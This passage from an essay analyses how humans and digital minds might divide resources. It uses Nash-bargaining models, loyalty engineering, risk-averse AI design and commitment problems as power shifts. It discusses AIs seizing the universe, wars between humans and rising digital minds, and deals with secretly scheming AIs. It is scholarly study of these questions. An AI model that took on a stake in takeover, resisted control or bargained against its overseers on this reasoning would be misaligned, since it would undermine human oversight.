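If no value can be assigned to never existing, the digital side's gain from a deal is undefined, so there is no Nash product to maximise. Shulman and Bostrom link this position to the philosopher Jan Narveson's slogan that morality is about "making people happy, not making happy people". On a strict version, humans have no duty to create digital minds, and a duty not to if it would harm people who already exist. But the strict version also implies that we have no moral reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations, and most people reject it because of implications like this. A weaker version gives existing people extra weight without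 ignoring everyone else, which in the model means a larger bargaining weight for humans. With a human weight of 0.75 and a digital fallback of 0, humans get 81%.

A total utilitarian delegate counts every good life that never happens as a loss, and might call the failure to create digital minds an existential catastrophe. In the table, this delegate wins less for digital minds despite having so much at stake. The Nash solution is scale invariant, so the size of the lost future gives the delegate no leverage. The outcome depends on how much worse never existing is than living without property, relative to what property would add. In the table, that difference is 0.2. If it were 0.75, the delegate would let humans own everything, as long as they created the minds.

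Other delegates would be in less of a hurry. Some views give strong reasons to avoid creating lives not worth living but no reason to create good ones. A delegate for such a view would be content if nobody created digital minds, and would agree to their creation only with firm guarantees against mass suffering. Shulman and Bostrom think any compromise should include measures to prevent misery that takes few resources to produce, even if humans have to give something up.

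### Before and after creation

Shulman and Bostrom ask separately how we should view the prospect of creating super-beneficiaries and how we should respond if they already exist. The second question is simpler in one respect, because minds that already exist can be better or worse off. But the disagreement point also changes, because humans can no longer withhold existence. What the minds would get without an agreement then depends on what they hold, what protects them and how well they could fight.

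This change could stop humans from creating the minds. Shulman and Bostrom describe an argument by Nicholas Agar that humans have reason to oppose the creation of beings with superior moral claims, because humans would then owe them resources. A similar worry arises if the new minds would have superior power. In the earlier example, where humans have a 10% chance of winning a fight that would destroy a fifth of all resources, the bargain gives humans 18%. If humans expect that outcome and value resources linearly, they will prefer to keep their 25% and not create the minds.

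Both sides lose by this if a good life for digital minds is better than none. A binding agreement before creation would give humans 62.5% and digital minds 37.5%. But the minds can't promise anything before they exist, so their designers would have to try to build minds that will keep the agreement.

### Designing the fallback

The designers of a digital mind may choose what it wants, and thereby decide how content it will be without a deal, whereas no party to the bargaining chose what the human negotiators want.

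Some wants cost nothing to satisfy. Shulman and Bostrom imagine a mind that wants there to be at least fourteen stars. It has what it wants already, so humans have nothing to offer it, and it has no reason to object if they take everything. (Some philosophers would deny that so odd a preference contributes to anyone's well-being.)

Designers could instead build minds that need little but always have some use for more. This reverses the roles in the satiable example: the digital side has the power curve with α ≈ 0.0114, and humans have linear values. If neither side gets anything without a deal, digital minds receive 1.1% of the resources and humans 98.9%. If the minds already hold 1% and the rest would go unused without a deal, they receive 24.2%. If they already hold 25%, they receive 55.7%.

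A modest holding matters even more if both sides are satiable. If both start from nothing, they split the resources equally. If digital minds hold 1% and humans hold nothing, digital minds get about 95%, because they are nearly content to wait while humans badly need a first small share. The remaining 5% is still worth about 0.97 to humans, on a scale where owning everything is worth 1.

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes shaping preferences in this way for safety. An AI system that values resources linearly and has a 50% chance of seizing the universe would cooperate only for more than half of it. The essay recommends the utility function 1 − e^(−0.01w), where w is the AI's wealth in dollars. An AI with this function and the same chance of seizing the universe would cooperate for about $394, or roughly 10 cents a day, if it thought there was a 51% chance that humans would pay.

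This is the exponential curve from earlier, under which a side that already holds 1% gets barely more than 1%. By choosing between the two curves, designers also decide whether a small holding gives the minds much bargaining power.

The method could fail if training taught an AI to avoid small gambles but not attempts to take over the world. No payment would satisfy a risk-averse AI that was more confident a takeover would succeed than that it would be paid. Forethought also suggests paying such systems tens to thousands of times more than the minimum, partly because they may be moral patients (beings whose interests matter morally). If someone designed an AI to cooperate for little pay, the amount it accepts is a poor guide to what it is owed.

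### Building in consent

Designers could go further and make digital minds care about human privileges directly. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of digital minds who have very good lives, want to preserve the arrangement, and would design their successors to want the same. This would help protect humans once they became a small, slow minority.

Even mild loyalty to humans could change the division. Let r be the value that digital minds place on a unit of resources held by humans, relative to a unit of their own. If values are linear, bargaining weights are equal and neither side gets anything without a deal, the human share is 1/(2(1 − r)), capped at 100%.

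| Value of a human unit to digital minds (r) | Human share | Value of the deal to digital minds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.5 |
| 1/5 | 62.5% | 0.5 |
| 1/3 | 75% | 0.5 |
| 1/2 | 100% | 0.5 |

Digital minds that value humans' resources half as much as their own give up everything in the bargain. By their own standards, they do as well as minds that have no loyalty to humans and keep half. Someone who thinks well-being is getting what one wants may see no harm in this. On other theories of well-being, it matters whether minds that own nothing can still have good experiences, friendships and achievements.

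Shaping a mind may be unacceptable even if the outcome is acceptable, as the earlier comparison with engineering a child's loyalties suggests. Parents teach their children to respect existing institutions, but the children can argue back. Many people would object to engineering sperm and eggs to produce the same respect, even if the procedure were safe and available to everyone, because it bypasses the child's mind.

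Shulman and Bostrom's partial defence was that designers have to give a digital mind some preferences, and might spare it the inner conflict of an engineered child, such as terrible guilt about disappointing its parents. Avoiding that conflict, if technically possible, would be a real difference. But having to choose some preferences doesn't show that designers may choose whichever ones benefit themselves. They could instead build minds that care about their own interests as much as humans care about theirs. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) expects that companies will train AI systems not to advocate for their own rights, so that the companies can continue to own them and keep most of the profit from their labour. If so, the systems' silence would not be evidence that they had no grievances.

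### When human power is falling

Digital minds may also become stronger relative to humans. Under the fight formula with equal weights, if a fight would destroy half of all resources (k = 0.5), the human share depends on the human chance of winning at the time of the bargain.

| Human chance of winning | Human share, linear values | Human share, satiable values | Value of that share to satiable humans |
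|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 70% | 11.3% | 0.975 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 1.7% | 0.955 |
| 0.1 | 30% | 0.7% | 0.945 |

With linear values, each fall of 10 percentage points in humans' chance of winning lowers their share by 5 points. Humans therefore have an incentive to make a deal early, which could fix their share at 70% before it drops to 30%. A digital side that expects to grow stronger has an incentive to wait. Tomasik makes this point about the movement to reduce wild-animal suffering, comparing it to a startup whose founders turn down an early offer because they expect the company to be worth more later.

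Uncertainty about which side will gain power can give both sides a reason to settle early. Suppose that humans now have a 0.5 chance of winning, which will later become either 0.9 or 0.1 with equal probability. If both sides have linear values, each gets 50% on average whether they bargain now or later. But if humans are satiable, both sides would rather fix the human share at 3% now than wait. The digital side would get 97% instead of an expected share of about 94%, and humans value a certain 3% slightly more than an even gamble between 11.3% and 0.7%.

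Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) makes a similar argument about the United States and China. In its example, each country has an even chance of ending up with 10,000 units of resources or with 1. If each doubling of resources is worth the same amount to them, that gamble is worth as much as a guaranteed 100 units, while a deal could give each country 5,000. The benefit of the deal shrinks as it becomes clear who will win.

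### Why the rising side may not keep the deal

A side that gains power can later reopen an early deal. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, shows that this can cause a war even if both sides agree on the odds of winning and understand each other's aims perfectly. The declining side attacks to avoid the peace terms it would have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect the other side to attack.

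In the linear example, humans who fight while their chance of winning is 0.9 expect 45% of the resources, since fighting destroys half. If they wait until their chance is 0.1 and then bargain, the Nash solution gives them 30%, so they do better by fighting early. A permanent even split would be better for both sides, since the digital side expects only 5% from an early fight. In Fearon's model, the rising side later demands more than the Nash solution would give it, so much that the other side is barely willing to avoid war. Here, that would leave humans with 5%.

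The digital side could try to compensate humans by giving them everything until the balance of power shifts. If humans expected a 30% share afterwards, this offer would prevent a war only if the early period accounted for at least 21% of all the value at stake. If they expected 5%, the early period would have to account for at least 42%. When the long-run future is at stake, the early period is likely to account for only a tiny fraction of the value.

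Satiable humans have much less reason to fight if the later deal follows the Nash solution. Their 0.7% share would be worth 0.945 to them, compared with 0.893 for fighting early. But if the digital side later pushed them down to what they would get from a fight, the deal would be worth only about 0.1, and they would again prefer an early war. They therefore need a credible promise that they will later receive a very small share.

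A concession can also make the next one harder to refuse. In 1939, Finland declined to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands, partly because the Finns believed Stalin would use them to press for more. Powell (2006) argues that the same mechanism explains both such cases and wars against a rising power. Goldstein sees the same problem in disputes over whether AI systems may improve themselves or must accept an off-switch. Any compromise on these questions changes each side's strength in the next dispute.

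One remedy is for the rising side to limit its own strength, which Fearon shows can be in its interest if it avoids an attack. Goldstein therefore recommends capping improvements in AI capabilities. The two sides could also hand enforcement to AI systems built to uphold the agreement, though each side would have to verify what the other's systems do. A lasting deal also requires minds to keep their goals as they learn and change, which Tomasik thinks will be very hard to achieve over billions of years. Engineered loyalty could therefore be useful as a commitment device, even though it seems doubtful as a form of consent.

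Humans also have a commitment problem. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* points out that AI systems can't easily judge human promises, because humans control so much of what they see. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* therefore favours deals that both sides can verifiably complete soon. That approach makes sense for buying help with safety research, but an agreement to divide the long-run future would take too long to complete.

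### Whether an early baseline binds later minds

The digital minds that sign an early agreement may not be the ones that later become powerful. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (2025) considers deals with AI systems that secretly pursue their own goals but have less than a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future. These systems should expect stronger successors, possibly with different goals, to replace them, so they have a good reason to accept payment from humans. A foundation could hold the money for them until humans could check whether the systems had kept their side of the deal. But their successors would not have been paid or made any promises under that deal.

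People inherit treaties and property rules they never agreed to, so later minds aren't free of an agreement just because they didn't consent to it. But the case for binding them is weak if the terms reflect only how powerless their predecessors were. When humans have a 0.9 chance of winning a fight, digital minds get 30% because they would probably lose. Minds created a century later could reasonably ask why those odds should still determine what they own.

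One response is to let agreements expire. *How to Make the Future Better* recommends explicitly temporary commitments on AI rights and on the use of space, since nobody yet knows what the right rules are. It quotes Thomas Jefferson's view that every law naturally expires after 19 years, because the earth belongs to the living generation. For a mind that runs a thousand times faster than a human, 19 subjective years pass in about a week, so the parties would also have to agree on whose time to count. *Artificial Minds, Human Disagreement* (Bales and Gabriel, 2026) argues for continuing public deliberation while people disagree about whether AI systems are conscious, and terms that can change fit that approach better than permanent ones.

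But when agreements expire, the shift in power matters again. *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* warns that the stronger side will dictate the new terms, and that both sides may race to strengthen their positions before the old terms expire. In the linear example, humans would go from 70% to 30% at the first renewal. The essay also suggests letting people commit only a limited share of the future early, perhaps 10%. A permanent deal that covered only a tenth of all resources and gave that tenth to humans would be worth about 0.97 to them on the power curve. The other nine tenths would remain available for minds that do not yet exist.

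If the digital side's total share is fixed and its population grows a thousandfold, each mind gets a thousandth as much. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that people could turn garden waste into a baby every few minutes. Societies would then probably limit reproduction, or require parents to set aside enough money for each child in advance. A similar rule could require anyone, human or digital, who creates a digital mind to endow it from their own share. Later minds would then have something to live on while they bargained.
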